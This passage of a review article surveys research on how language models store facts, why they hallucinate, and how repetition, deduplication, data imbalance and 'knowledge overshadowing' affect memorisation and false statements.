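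They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters, on 10,000 random 13-digit identifiers or on 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had real prefixes and valid check digits, so their format did not distinguish them from real ones. Again, some false numbers scored as high as true ones, and all twelve runs used 14–22% more information than the minimum. Pretraining sped up learning but did not improve the final trade-off, even for ISBNs, whose prefixes the model may already have known.

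These results are good evidence that real networks make the predicted kind of error when trained to judge claims. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, which mostly write answers instead of judging claims, and whose developers don't supply a matching falsehood for every fact.

### How much a model can store

Whether memory is this scarce in practice depends on a model's capacity. In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2026) measured capacity by training models on random sequences. These sequences contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing information about them.

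Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used the same method. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 bits per sequence. If a trained model gives a sequence a probability of 2^−104, it has stored 600 bits about it. As they added sequences, the total number of bits stored rose and then levelled off, and they took the highest total as the capacity.

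*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) used controlled datasets to estimate how many bits of factual knowledge models stored. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels for its measurement.

| Study | What the model learned | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts | 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | About 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random sequences, training all parameters | 3.95 |
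| Tan and colleagues | Random sequences, training LoRA adapters | 2.0–3.4 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |
| Guo and Li | Which strings are true | About 2 |
| Guo and Li | Which identifiers or ISBNs are true, training LoRA adapters | 0.17–0.27 |

The estimates differ partly because they depend on the material and the length of training. Tan and colleagues found that stopping after 16,000 steps gave figures 14–34% lower than continuing to 256,000. The 0.78 figure is based on the most that models stored in a limited set of trials, so it is not an upper limit.

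The very low figures in the last row come from LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters called an adapter. Guo and Li attribute the low figures to limits on the changes such an adapter can make. But Tan and colleagues measured 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter on two Qwen2.5 models, using adapters that were even more limited in how they could change each layer's weights. The adapter's placement may explain more of the difference. Guo and Li attached adapters only to attention layers, while Tan and colleagues also attached them to feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, adapters on attention layers alone stored 0.53 bits per parameter, compared with 2.27 for adapters of similar size on feed-forward layers.

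Specifying one of 365 dates takes 8.5 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter, storing a birthday takes about four parameters. Storing the birthdays of 8 billion people would take about 34 billion parameters, with no room left for names or anything else. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters, even with 100 passes through the data.

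Li also looked for signs of a storage limit in released models, using 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity, such as what year an institution was founded or what a little-known researcher specialises in. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of model size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. Newer models were no more accurate on these questions than older ones of the same size, although models of a given size have improved rapidly at reasoning.

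This is consistent with a storage limit, but the choice of questions exaggerates the effect of model size. Li dropped any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which removes some of the evidence against the trend. Larger models also tend to train on more text, so storage doesn't explain all of their advantage.

Uneven coverage plays a role in Li's explanation that it doesn't play in Guo and Li's setting. In Li's explanation, each model retains facts above some frequency and loses those below it, and larger models have a lower cut-off, so capacity determines how many facts a model retains and exposure determines which ones. In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) found that models with too many facts to store also use their capacity less well when some facts are much more frequent than others. They propose pruning the training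 data.

### Rules, facts and the particular sample

Facts also have to share a model's capacity with everything else it learns. Guo and Li argue that grammar and other general patterns take precedence, because learning them reduces the training loss more than learning a rare fact does. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, turn this competition into a theorem. (Anxin Guo is an author of both papers, so they are not independent.)

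Xu and colleagues distinguish atomic facts, which a model has to store, from composite facts, which follow from atomic facts and a rule. For example, "Alice's father is Bob" and "Bob's mother is Carol" are atomic facts, and "Carol is Alice's grandmother" is a composite fact that follows from them. A model that has stored the atomic facts and the rule does not need to store the composite fact.

The information that a trained model *W* retains about its training sample *S* then has three parts:

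I(*W*; *S*) = I(*W*; Θ) + I(*W*; *B* | Θ) + I(*W*; *K* | *Z*)

I(*X*; *Y*) is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about *Y* from knowing *X*. A vertical bar means "given". The parts are as follows:

- I(*W*; Θ) is what the model has learned about the rules, Θ.
- I(*W*; *B* | Θ) is its memory of the atomic facts, *B*, beyond what the rules reveal.
- I(*W*; *K* | *Z*) is excess memory. *Z* is the full set of true claims, and *K* records which of them were in the training sample.

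Suppose someone already knows everything about Alice's family. If they can still tell from the model whether the sentence about her grandmother was in its training data, the model has excess memory.

If the model retains at most *C* units of information in total and accepts all *n*₁ atomic facts, then

false acceptance rate ≥ exp(−(*C* − *C*_rule − *C*_gen) / *n*₁)

*C*_rule is the least information needed to identify the rules with a given accuracy. *C*_gen is the least excess memory consistent with the generalisation gap, the difference between the model's average loss on unseen and seen examples. The units are nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. As in the earlier theorem, the bound holds in the limit where falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.

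A model with 10,000 nats of storage for 1,000 atomic facts and no rules to learn must accept at least e^−10 of the falsehoods, or about 1 in 22,000. If rules take up 3,000 of those nats, the minimum rises to e^−7, or about 1 in 1,100, which is 20 times as many.

Excess memory adds much less to the bound. Suppose there are 20,000 true claims, half of them in the training data, and the loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.1 higher on the unseen half. The theorem then guarantees only 50 nats of excess memory, which raises the minimum by about 5%. A model could have far more excess memory than its generalisation gap proves.

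Xu and colleagues tested the competition with transformers of 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters, trained on invented relations like those in Alice's family. The training data contained every atomic fact and a varying number of composite facts. To guarantee perfect recall, they set the acceptance threshold at the lowest probability the model gave to any true fact. They counted the false atomic claims that met this threshold.

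Small and medium-sized models generally accepted the fewest falsehoods when an intermediate share of the training data was composite facts, while larger models were less sensitive to the mixture. When the researchers increased the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 but kept the number of training facts the same, models of a given size generally accepted more falsehoods. The largest models were less affected, as we would expect if storage is limited.

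But these results are hard to interpret because a single poorly learned fact can lower the threshold for every claim. More rules may have made a few composite facts very hard to predict, which would have lowered the threshold and allowed more false atomic claims even if the model's memory of atomic facts was unchanged. Xu and colleagues did not measure the three kinds of information directly, and they describe the evidence as qualitative.

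Both theorems also assume facts are more random than many are. A tester that treats every pairing of a person and a date as a separate claim, and uses 10 bits per birthday, accepts about 0.36 wrong dates per person (364/1,024). A model that uses the rule that everyone has exactly one birthday can store the date without error in 8.5 bits. The bound with rules also requires perfect recall of atomic facts, so it doesn't describe a model that forgets some of them to avoid falsehoods. Both theorems give minimum requirements and don't show how training divides up a model's capacity.

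### Two kinds of memorisation

The decomposition is still useful because it separates two things that people call memorisation. Memory of atomic facts prevents false claims, and each additional nat per fact lowers the minimum false acceptance rate by a factor of about 2.7. Excess memory records which true claims were in the sample, which takes up capacity without helping the model tell true claims from false ones. The memorisation that Feldman proved useful is mostly factual, because it concerns labels that a model could not infer.

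Word-for-word recital doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the training examples in this theory are facts with no particular wording, but the distinction extends naturally to wording. The wording of a famous prayer is a fact about the world, whereas the wording of one forum post that repeats a well-known fact is a detail of the sample. The references that GPT-4.1 reproduced for Niimi are facts in this sense, and for such facts Niimi is right that better memory goes with less hallucination. For incidental wording, the theory suggests that recital and hallucination could increase together, because a model of fixed capacity that stores more forum posts exactly has less room for facts.

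Experiments show that models can memorise different amounts about their particular training samples while learning a skill. Morris and colleagues found that models memorised their dataset until they ran out of capacity. On still larger datasets, the models memorised less as they began to learn general patterns.

The training method also affects how much a model stores. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter on three-digit addition in two ways. In supervised training it learned from the correct answers, and in reinforcement learning it was rewarded for its own correct answers. At equal accuracy, the adapter stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples under supervised training as under reinforcement learning. The researchers also planted two-digit secrets in some of the training answers. The adapter stored 92% of the information in them under supervised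 training but none under reinforcement learning, because it rarely produced a secret by chance and so had almost no opportunity to be rewarded for one.

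## Training experiments that change how often a fact appears

Researchers can separate the effect of frequency from that of other qualities of common facts, such as simplicity and age, by setting the frequency themselves. They can't do this with counts from ordinary text. For example, they could invent 1,000 people, randomly choose which ones appear once and which appear 100 times, and train a model on the resulting text. On average, the two groups would differ only in how often they appear, so frequency must explain any consistent difference in how accurately the model answers questions about them.

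In a training set of fixed size, mentioning some people more often also changes how many people the text covers and how evenly it covers them. Experiments that seem to contradict each other often differ in which of these three things they changed.

### Varying the share of facts seen once

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (PNAS, February 2026), Miao and Kearns tested Kalai and Vempala's lower bound, under which a model's hallucination rate is at least roughly its monofact rate minus its miscalibration. They began with bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. Each fact was a row of six items from the film database IMDb: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year.

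The researchers gave each fact a random number of copies, drawn from a Pareto distribution, so that most facts had few copies and a handful had very many. They then sampled 10,000 statements from these copies to train each model. They could set the monofact rate anywhere between 0 and 100% by changing the shape of the distribution.

Each trained model generated 10,000 statements. The share of false ones rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0% when every training fact was repeated to about 50% when none was. Under the bound, a rate as low as 50% at the top end requires miscalibration of around 50% or more. Miao and Kearns did find that miscalibration rose with the monofact rate.

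They then fine-tuned four small transformers on invented biographies. Each biography gave a name and six details, such as a birth date and an employer, in wording drawn from four sets of templates. Every training set contained 10,000 biographies, but the monofact rate varied between sets, from 15.5% to 99.8%. In T5-Small, the model they report in most detail, lower monofact rates led to faster learning, fewer hallucinations and more accurate answers.

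Miao and Kearns measured two error rates. The hallucination rate is the share of statements that are false when the model writes freely, while "inaccuracy" is the error rate when it completes a prompt such as "[Name]'s birthday is". A model can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Repeating a few of the examples

Miscalibration lowers the bound on hallucination, so a model that is overconfident about true statements could hallucinate less than a calibrated one. Miao and Kearns created this overconfidence by repeating a randomly chosen part of the training data. In a bigram model trained on 5,000 statements, giving extra weight to 312 of them (about 6%) halved hallucination in some cases.

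The T5-Small experiment used a training set with a monofact rate of 27.65% and, from two-thirds of the way through training, repeated 5% of the biographies ten times each. Hallucination fell by roughly 40% and miscalibration rose. Errors on prompted questions dipped slightly and then stayed level. Without the repetition, those errors kept falling slowly while hallucination stayed high, so the repetition prevented some later gains in accuracy.

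The best time to repeat examples depended on the kind of network. T5 is an encoder–decoder, in which one part processes the input and another generates the output. GPT-2 is a decoder-only model, like most chatbots, and processes all text in a single pass from left to right.

| Model | Hallucination after early repetition | Hallucination after late repetition |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | Little change | About 40% lower |
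| T5-Large | Little change | Lower |
| GPT-2 Medium | 8–10% lower | Higher |
| GPT-2 Large | 8–10% lower | Higher |

Repeating examples both early and late had little effect on any of the four. Miao and Kearns suspect that the reversal comes from differences in how the two architectures use attention, but they did not test this. The GPT-2 results are more relevant to chatbots, so the 40% reduction is a poor guide to what late repetition would do in chatbots. The increase in GPT-2 doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum hallucination rate that a miscalibrated model can exceed.

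Miao and Kearns attribute the reduction to "confidence redistribution" rather than simple memorisation. They argue that repetition shifts probability towards the repeated biographies, so the model samples less often from its low-confidence outputs, where facts seen once are hard to tell from plausible falsehoods.

If that is right, T5-Small may have hallucinated less without knowing more. The repeated 5% made up about a third of the biographies in the final stage of training (5,000 of 14,500). If the model wrote about those 500 people a third of the time and got their details right, hallucination would fall by about a third, even with no change in what it knew about everyone else. The results for prompted questions were no better than under ordinary training, which fits this explanation.

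Miao and Kearns acknowledge that a model may come to favour repeated facts. They compare this to a version of Anthropic's Claude that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features. Such a shift would be of little use to someone asking about a particular person, because the question already specifies the subject. Miao and Kearns expect that repeating only the facts seen once would work better than repeating random ones, but they have not tried it.

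### Rarity, unevenness and the number of facts

In these experiments, the most uneven training sets produced the least hallucination, although Niimi attributes hallucination to uneven coverage. When the monofact rate was near 100%, nearly everyone appeared only once, so coverage was almost perfectly even, yet the models hallucinated most. Unevenness itself therefore did not cause the hallucination, and the rarity of facts is a more plausible cause.

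The bigram results don't quite show that rarity causes hallucination, because a bigram model depends only on relative frequencies. Suppose the training data contains two invented facts, "Ann, Lee, Film 1" and "Bob, Lee, Film 2". The model chooses the film based only on "Lee", regardless of whether the statement began with Ann or Bob. If each fact appears once, half of the generated statements combine the wrong actor and film. If each appears ten times, half are still wrong, although the monofact rate has dropped from 100% to zero. If Ann's fact appears nine times and Bob's once, only 18% are wrong. In this example, hallucination falls when one fact makes up more of the data, but not when every fact is repeated equally.

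Miao and Kearns observed the same thing on a larger scale. As they repeated more of the statements, the effect of repetition eventually disappeared, and hallucination was back at its original level once they had repeated all of them.

The absolute number of times a fact appears can matter in a transformer, because each repetition updates the parameters again. But the T5-Small experiment changed several things at once. A set of 10,000 biographies with a monofact rate of 15.5% can cover at most about 5,800 people, compared with nearly 10,000 at 99.8%. The model trained at the lower rate therefore also had fewer people to learn, and they appeared less evenly in its training data.

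Three training sets of 10,000 invented people would separate the effect of rarity from the effect of uneven coverage. The first would mention each person once, the second would mention each person ten times, and the third would mention half of them twice and the other half 18 times. Comparing the first two sets would show the effect of rarity when coverage is even. Comparing the second and third would show the effect of uneven coverage when nobody appears only once. Ordinary text could pad all three sets to the same length.

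### When to concentrate and when to flatten

Whether a developer should spread exposure evenly depends largely on how much training each fact gets. Suppose a model needs 20 exposures to learn a fact, and there is room for 10,000 statements about 1,000 facts. Spread evenly, each fact gets ten exposures and the model learns none of them. Concentrated on 500 facts, the same statements teach the model all 500. With room for 100,000 statements, even coverage gives every fact 100 exposures, and concentration only wastes space. (Real learning curves are less abrupt, but the reasoning holds wherever the first few exposures achieve little.)

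Zucchet and colleagues found that uneven exposure shortens the stall before a model learns about individuals. They also looked for the best degree of unevenness. For a transformer with 44 million parameters, they made the frequency of the person ranked *k* proportional to 1/*k*^α, so α = 0 gives everyone equal exposure and α = 1 gives Zipf's law. The stall was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the number of people.

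The researchers think the model stalls because it first has to learn which words to attend to. To predict somebody's employer, it must attend to the person's name, and until it does, the training signal goes mostly to irrelevant words. Seeing the same people often makes the link between names and details easier to learn. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed the stall, the stall disappeared.

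Once the model has learned to use names, an even distribution works best, so Zucchet and colleagues trained first on a small group of people and then on everyone equally. When the population was large, the model learned more this way than from a fixed uneven mix.

Models also seem to become better at memorising as training goes on. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that a 12-layer model, trained on sequences whose frequencies followed Zipf's law, needed fewer presentations to learn the rarer ones. The number needed fell with frequency rank *k* as *k*^−0.7, so a sequence of rank 1,000 needed about one twenty-fifth as many presentations as one of rank 10. It still took about four times as long to learn, because it appeared a hundred times less often.

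When the researchers switched a trained model to new data, it needed fewer presentations than before for sequences of the same rank, so the rare sequences were not simply easier. This is a problem for any fixed exposure threshold, such as Niimi's 1,248 citations, because the number of exposures a text needs depends on when in training it appears.

A model's finite capacity is another reason to limit its training data. *Cram Less to Fit More* reports that a model's accuracy on facts drops below what its capacity allows whenever the training data hold more information than it can store, even when every fact appears equally often. As an idealised example of this loss, suppose a model can store 8,500 bits. A birthday takes 8.5 bits, so the model can store 1,000 birthdays exactly. If it instead spreads those bits evenly over 2,000 people, it can narrow each birthday down to about 19 dates and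 will guess only about 105 of the 2,000 correctly.

Ye and colleagues' method uses the training loss to identify facts that take up space but cannot be learned. It removes those facts from the training data and gives rarer, learnable facts more weight. On an annotated copy of Wikipedia, this pruning let GPT2-Small, with 110 million parameters, memorise 1.3 times as many facts as ordinary training did, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full data. Pruning improves the model's overall accuracy, but the model cannot learn the removed facts, so it would need to decline questions about them to avoid inventing answers.

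Dropping facts is a bad idea when a model has room for them. *AFCS* (2026) describes a way to write additional training text from the facts in source documents. Turning every fact into several question-and-answer pairs produced better results than writing one pair per fact, and better results than keeping half the facts and writing correspondingly more pairs for each. The study's models included ones with 7 and 32 billion parameters, at least 60 times the size of GPT2-Small, so capacity probably constrained them much less.

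The rest of the training text also affects how much of a model's capacity goes to facts. Xu and colleagues discuss work in which mixing random facts with more structured text produced sudden jumps in how many facts a model learned. While facts make up a tiny share of the text, the model uses its capacity mainly for grammar and other patterns. As that share grows, storing facts eventually reduces the loss more than storing further patterns would, and capacity shifts abruptly to facts. The share at which this happens depends on the model's size, and a mixture that suits a large model can leave a small one knowing almost none of the facts.

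Such jumps are real thresholds, unlike the midpoint of Niimi's fitted curve. But they are thresholds in the share of the whole training mixture devoted to facts, and if the models or the surrounding text differ, one fact can be above a threshold while another with the same exposure count is below it.

These results are compatible with Miao and Kearns's because the studies measured success differently. Ye and colleagues measured how many questions the model answered correctly, which favours a flatter distribution when the model can't store every fact. Miao and Kearns measured falsehoods in free writing, which a model can limit by writing mostly about the people whose facts it has learned best.

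### Removing duplicates

Developers routinely delete repeated passages from training data, a practice called deduplication. If repetition raises recital and lowers hallucination, deduplication should do the reverse.

It is well established that language models recite text more often when it is repeated in their training data. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing repeated text from prompts, cites a 2022 result by Lee and colleagues in which deleting exact duplicates reduced verbatim memorisation about tenfold. It also cites evidence that near-copies contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact copies. A filter that removes only identical passages therefore leaves much of the repetition that causes memorisation.

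The expected rise in hallucination is much less certain. Deleting 99 of 100 identical passages lowers the exposure count of every fact in them, but a fact that also appears in other wordings remains well covered. The model may not have learned the fact very well from identical copies anyway. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, a 4-billion-parameter model learned 20 invented facts one after another. By the end, it correctly answered 2.9% of questions about the first 19 when trained on one repeated statement of each fact, and 36.8% when trained on varied examples.

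Miao and Kearns argue that their findings challenge universal deduplication, because strategic repetition reduced hallucination. Their case is weaker for decoder-only models, in which late repetition increased hallucination. They also warn that heavy repetition could impair skills that rely on general rules, such as arithmetic.

An alternative is to repeat each string only until the model has learned it. Ghosh and colleagues temporarily removed strings from training once a model had learned them and was likely to start memorising them. Memorisation fell, and performance on new strings became more even and often better on average. However, most of the strings came from artificial grammars, where learning means picking up rules. A similar schedule for arbitrary facts would have to deal with the model forgetting facts while they are left out of training.

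### What researchers have measured together

The most direct test of the shared-cause claim would check whether repetition lowers hallucination and raises word-for-word recital in the same training run. No published experiment appears to have measured both outcomes on the same facts, but several have measured one of them alongside factual knowledge.

To track hallucination as their model learned, Zucchet and colleagues tested it on people missing from the training data. Early in training, its predictions for these people followed the overall distribution of birthplaces and employers, which is the best possible prediction without information about the individual. When the model began to learn about individuals, it also began to give wrong details about unseen people with unwarranted confidence, though it was less confident about them than about people in the training data.

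This is some of the best experimental evidence that knowledge and hallucination develop together, as we would expect under the single-mechanism version. It also shows that how a model handles a fact doesn't depend only on how often it saw that fact. The model never saw the unseen people in training, yet it hallucinated more about them because of what it learned about others. The experiment doesn't cover recital, because the researchers deliberately tested knowledge in wordings the model had not seen.

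Wei and colleagues measured how well models recited biographies from their training data and how well they knew the facts in them. Both generally improved as the number of copies of a biography rose from 0 to 256, but a model could complete a biography and still get the same detail wrong when asked a plain question. With 16 copies, their 8-billion-parameter model recovered a missing detail nearly 100% of the time if the prompt supplied the rest of the biography, but did significantly worse if the prompt gave only the name.

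Repeating an item in training can even make a model worse at it. Wei and colleagues used WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about which of two words fits a gap in a sentence. They inserted some of the puzzles into the training data as multiple-choice questions, then tested the model on them as sentences to complete. The more copies the model had seen, the less accurate it became. However, these puzzles test language and common sense rather than arbitrary facts.

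Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, looked for conditions that favour reciting training text over learning the facts in it. They wrote documents about invented events in five styles, including news articles and blog posts, along with plain fact sheets on the same events. They trained models on one kind of material at a time, which always made up 5% of a mixture with ordinary web text, and tested the models with multiple-choice questions.

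The models memorised the fact sheets almost perfectly, but the fact sheets improved their accuracy on the questions less than any other material did. With the varied documents, accuracy rose within the first 500 training steps, well before the strongest models could recite all the endings. When the researchers raised the share of invented text to 50% or 100%, the models appeared only to memorise it.

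Part of this contrast comes from the fixed 5% budget. The training set had only about 66 fact sheets, so the models went through them many more times than through the documents, and the two differed in repetition as well as style. Accuracy also rose on questions about events the models had never read about, so some of the gain came from learning what this kind of invented material is like. Even so, Kirchenbauer and colleagues show that a model can recite a text almost perfectly and still answer questions about it poorly.

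Comparing two studies hints at how the timing of repetition affects recital and hallucination. Wei and colleagues found that their 1-billion-parameter model retained nothing measurable from texts inserted only in the first quarter of pretraining, while texts inserted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread throughout. In Miao and Kearns's GPT-2 models, late repetition raised hallucination and early repetition lowered it. If both patterns held in one decoder-only model, late repetition would increase both recital and hallucination, contrary to what the single-mechanism version predicts. The comparison is loose because Wei and colleagues pretrained on 100 billion tokens, while Miao and Kearns fine-tuned on 10,000 short biographies, which gave early examples much less time to fade.

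### A joint test

A proper test would train a decoder-only model on text about invented people, with researchers randomly assigning how many times each person is mentioned. For half of the people at each number of mentions, every mention would be an identical copy, and for the other half, each mention would be worded differently. The researchers would add ordinary text to keep the total length of the training data constant and use the same number of people in every run, so that mentioning one person more often did not mean mentioning another less.

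The researchers would then measure three things for each person:

- whether the model, given the start of a training passage, continues it word for word for 50 tokens
- how many false details it gives when asked to write about the person by name
- how often it answers direct questions correctly, answers them wrongly or declines to answer

Asking about people by name stops the model from lowering its hallucination rate by writing only about people whose details it has learned. Asking about people who never appear in training would show how readily it invents details in general. Repeating the whole experiment with exposure early or late in training would test whether the GPT-2 result on timing extends to recital.

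If one process drives both outcomes, the model should more reliably recite passages about the people it makes fewer false statements about, whether it trained on identical copies or new wordings. If recital rises steeply with identical copies while errors fall mainly with new wordings, then exposure predicts both outcomes but affects them differently. If recital rises but errors don't fall at any level of exposure, that would favour the view that the two are separate failures.

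To rule out two separate mechanisms that each respond to exposure, researchers would also need to change memorisation while keeping exposure fixed. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a training method that might make this possible, with a setting that strengthens memorisation of the same text. Raising the setting from 0 to 0.8 reduced the average loss from 31.89 to 26.58 on mid-frequency sequences and from 32.40 to 27.21 on high-frequency ones. The paper concludes that models memorise frequent sequences under weaker pressure to memorise, but in these figures the mid-frequency sequences have the lower loss at both settings.

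With such a method, two models could train on the same biographies and differ only in how strongly they memorise them. The single-mechanism version predicts that the model that recites the biographies more will also make fewer false statements about the people in them. If it makes just as many, recitation and hallucination can vary independently, even though exposure affects both.

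## Experiments on common facts displacing rare ones

A model can also get a fact wrong because a similar fact appears much more often in the training data. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, imagine a corpus in which "Brand A shoes are red" appears 1,000 times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue". A model asked about the colour of Brand B's shoes may answer "red", because it has linked "shoes are" to "red" and the brand hardly affects its answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, called this overshadowing.

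Training may not correct the error because doing so would barely reduce the loss. A model that ignores the brand does best by matching the overall frequencies, so it gives "red" a probability of 1,000/1,001. Its average loss on the colour is then 0.008, which is the most it could save by learning to use the brand. This maximum reduction would be 0.06 per sentence at a ratio of 100:1, 0.30 at 10:1, and 0.69 if the two sentences were equally common.

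The error in this example depends on how common the fact is relative to the competing one. If both sentences appeared 100 times as often, a model that ignores the brand would still give "blue" a probability of about 0.001. The toy formula for birthdays can't produce this error because it leaves out everyone else's birthday.

Zhang and colleagues found apparent cases of common facts displacing rarer ones in OLMo, whose training text is public. When OLMo was asked for outstanding male nurses, its list included a footballer and a woman. The training text mentioned female nurses 112,177 times and male nurses 5,124 times, so male nurses were outnumbered but not rare. When asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, OLMo named Albert Einstein. The imbalance in that case was only 11,365 to 7,265, which suggests that models handle "not" badly for other reasons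 too. These were a few hand-picked prompts, so they don't show how common the problem is.

### Changing the ratio

To test the effect of imbalance, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on invented statements. The questions were about when or where an event happened, a person's gender, or who did or did not fit a description. The ratio of common to rare examples was 10:1, 25:1, 50:1 or 100:1.

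*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by largely the same group, includes a sample of such training data at a ratio of 5:1. Five unrelated events, one of them a musician's discovery of jazz, all have the location "Dubai". A sixth, in which a company called Majorette moves its headquarters, has the location "Istanbul". Overshadowing occurs if the model answers "Dubai" when asked about Majorette.

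Both papers measure it with a relative hallucination rate:

relative rate = P(common answer, given the rare question) / P(common answer, given a common question)

If a model answers "Dubai" to 90% of the Dubai questions and 45% of the Istanbul ones, its relative rate is 50%. An answer of "Cairo" to an Istanbul question would be wrong but would not count, so the rate covers only errors in which the common answer replaces the rare one. These are the 2024 results for questions about when an event happened:

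| Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 36.6% | 43.0% | 55.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 24.0% | 29.2% | 34.6% | 45.9% |
| Phi-2, 2.8 billion | 23.1% | 37.5% | 42.8% | 50.1% |
| Pythia, 410 million | 16.5% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 26.3% |

The rate also rose with the ratio on the other tasks. On questions about location, GPT-J's rate rose from 28.8% to 76.0%. On questions with and without "not", Llama 2's rate was already 72.7% at a ratio of 10:1. With random tokens instead of language, Llama 2 and Mistral both reached 100% at 100:1.

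According to the 2025 paper, each set of statements contained one rare statement at every ratio, and only the number of common ones changed. The rare fact therefore appeared the same number of times while errors about it increased. This is the best evidence that uneven coverage causes hallucination separately from rarity, which the repetition experiments could not show.

The evidence is limited, as the 2025 data contained only ten rare statements per ratio for each natural-language task. It also concerns a common answer rather than a common fact, since no single Dubai event appeared more often than the Istanbul one. The models had learned to answer "Dubai" to questions of that form, much as other models answer "red" to questions about colour.

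### The law of overshadowing

Zhang and colleagues went on in 2025 to look for a formula that would predict the rate. They trained models from scratch on sentences of random tokens and varied one property at a time. The relative rate *R* roughly followed three separate equations:

R(*P*) = α log(*P*/*P*_c)

R(*L*) = β log(*L*/*L*_c)

R(*S*) = γ log(*S*/*S*_c)

*P* is relative popularity, the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones. *L* is relative length, the number of tokens in the question divided by the number that distinguish it from the common one. *S* is the number of parameters in the model, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. In each equation, doubling *P*, *L* or *S* always adds the same number of percentage points.

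Relative length is the least obvious of the three. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only one of the seven words, "singer", separates the question from more common ones about North Korea, so *L* is 7. One model completed this sentence with "Kim Jong Un". The researchers also varied relative length in prompts to GPT-4o, a commercial model. When the prompt described a dead cat being placed in Schrödinger's box and asked how likely it was to be alive, the answer was 0%. When they described the box at greater length, so that "dead" was a smaller part of the prompt, the answer was 50%, as in the famous thought experiment.

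Well-known references may similarly displace lesser-known ones. DeepSeek-V3 attributed the paper "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures" to Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws. GPT-4.1's conflated Goodfellow reference could have the same cause.

The researchers then used the equations to predict error rates for models fine-tuned on natural-language tasks. The predictions were accurate, with an average relative error of 8.0%, or about 4 percentage points when the true rate is 50%. However, the researchers had set the ratios themselves. In ordinary text, nobody can list every competing fact and count how often it appears, and Zhang and colleagues leave this problem open.

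The rate also depends on the task, so the ratio alone is not enough to predict it. In the 2024 results, Llama 2's rate at 10:1 was 78.5% on random tokens and 45.7% on questions about time. Individual models do not follow the logarithm closely either. In the table above, doubling the ratio from 25:1 to 50:1 added 8.4 points for Llama 2 and 12.2 for Mistral, while doubling it again to 100:1 added 11.7 points for Llama 2 and 4.2 for Mistral.

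The effect of model size is the weakest part of the law. In the 2024 random-token tests, the rate averaged over the four ratios was 77.3% for the smallest Pythia model (160 million parameters) and 82.1% for the largest (2.8 billion). At 100:1, however, the smallest model had the higher rate, 95.8% compared with 92.7%. Llama 2 and Mistral averaged about 90%, but they differ from Pythia in more than size.

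Zhang and colleagues compare their law with the logarithmic trends that Carlini and colleagues found for recital. The parallel is loose, because the law uses a ratio of lengths within the question, whereas Carlini and colleagues measured the length of the whole prompt. The comparison still complicates Niimi's claim. Adding Dubai examples strengthens the model's memory of the common answer and makes it more likely to get the Istanbul question wrong, so memorisation and hallucination increase together, though for different facts.

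### Longer training

The law may describe only one stage of training. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on random tokens and tested them after every pass through the data. The relative rate often approached 100% early on and then fell to 0%. Models with more training data needed more passes to recover, but larger models needed fewer, contrary to what the law would suggest.

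Recovery was also faster at higher ratios, but this result is hard to interpret because the total amount of text stayed fixed, which left the models far fewer rare statements to learn at higher ratios. With six tokens per statement, 2.6 million tokens hold about 72,000 rare statements at 5:1 and only 4,300 at 100:1.

Huang, Yan and colleagues explain the recovery by tracking where the loss comes from. At first, most of it comes from the common statements, so training mainly improves the model's predictions of those. Once the model predicts them well, the rare statements make up a larger share of the remaining loss, and further training reduces errors on them. During the recovery, some attention heads also began to give more weight to the token that distinguished a rare question from a common one.

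If this is right, how often a model sees a fact still matters, but the model needs to see it more often when competing facts are common. The researchers suggest that rare facts stay overshadowed in large pretrained models because the training data are so large and varied that rare statements never get enough optimisation. It remains unclear why Zhang and colleagues' models, which they trained until the results settled, had not also recovered.

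### Correcting the answer without retraining

Some overshadowed facts must still be present in the model, because a change in how it chooses its words can recover them. The 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues proposes a method called CoDA. It removes one token of the prompt at a time and checks whether the probabilities of the next token change. If they hardly do, the model is ignoring the token that was removed. CoDA then scores each plausible next token *y* as follows:

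score(*y*) = log P(*y*, given the full prompt) − log P(*y*, given the prompt without the ignored token)

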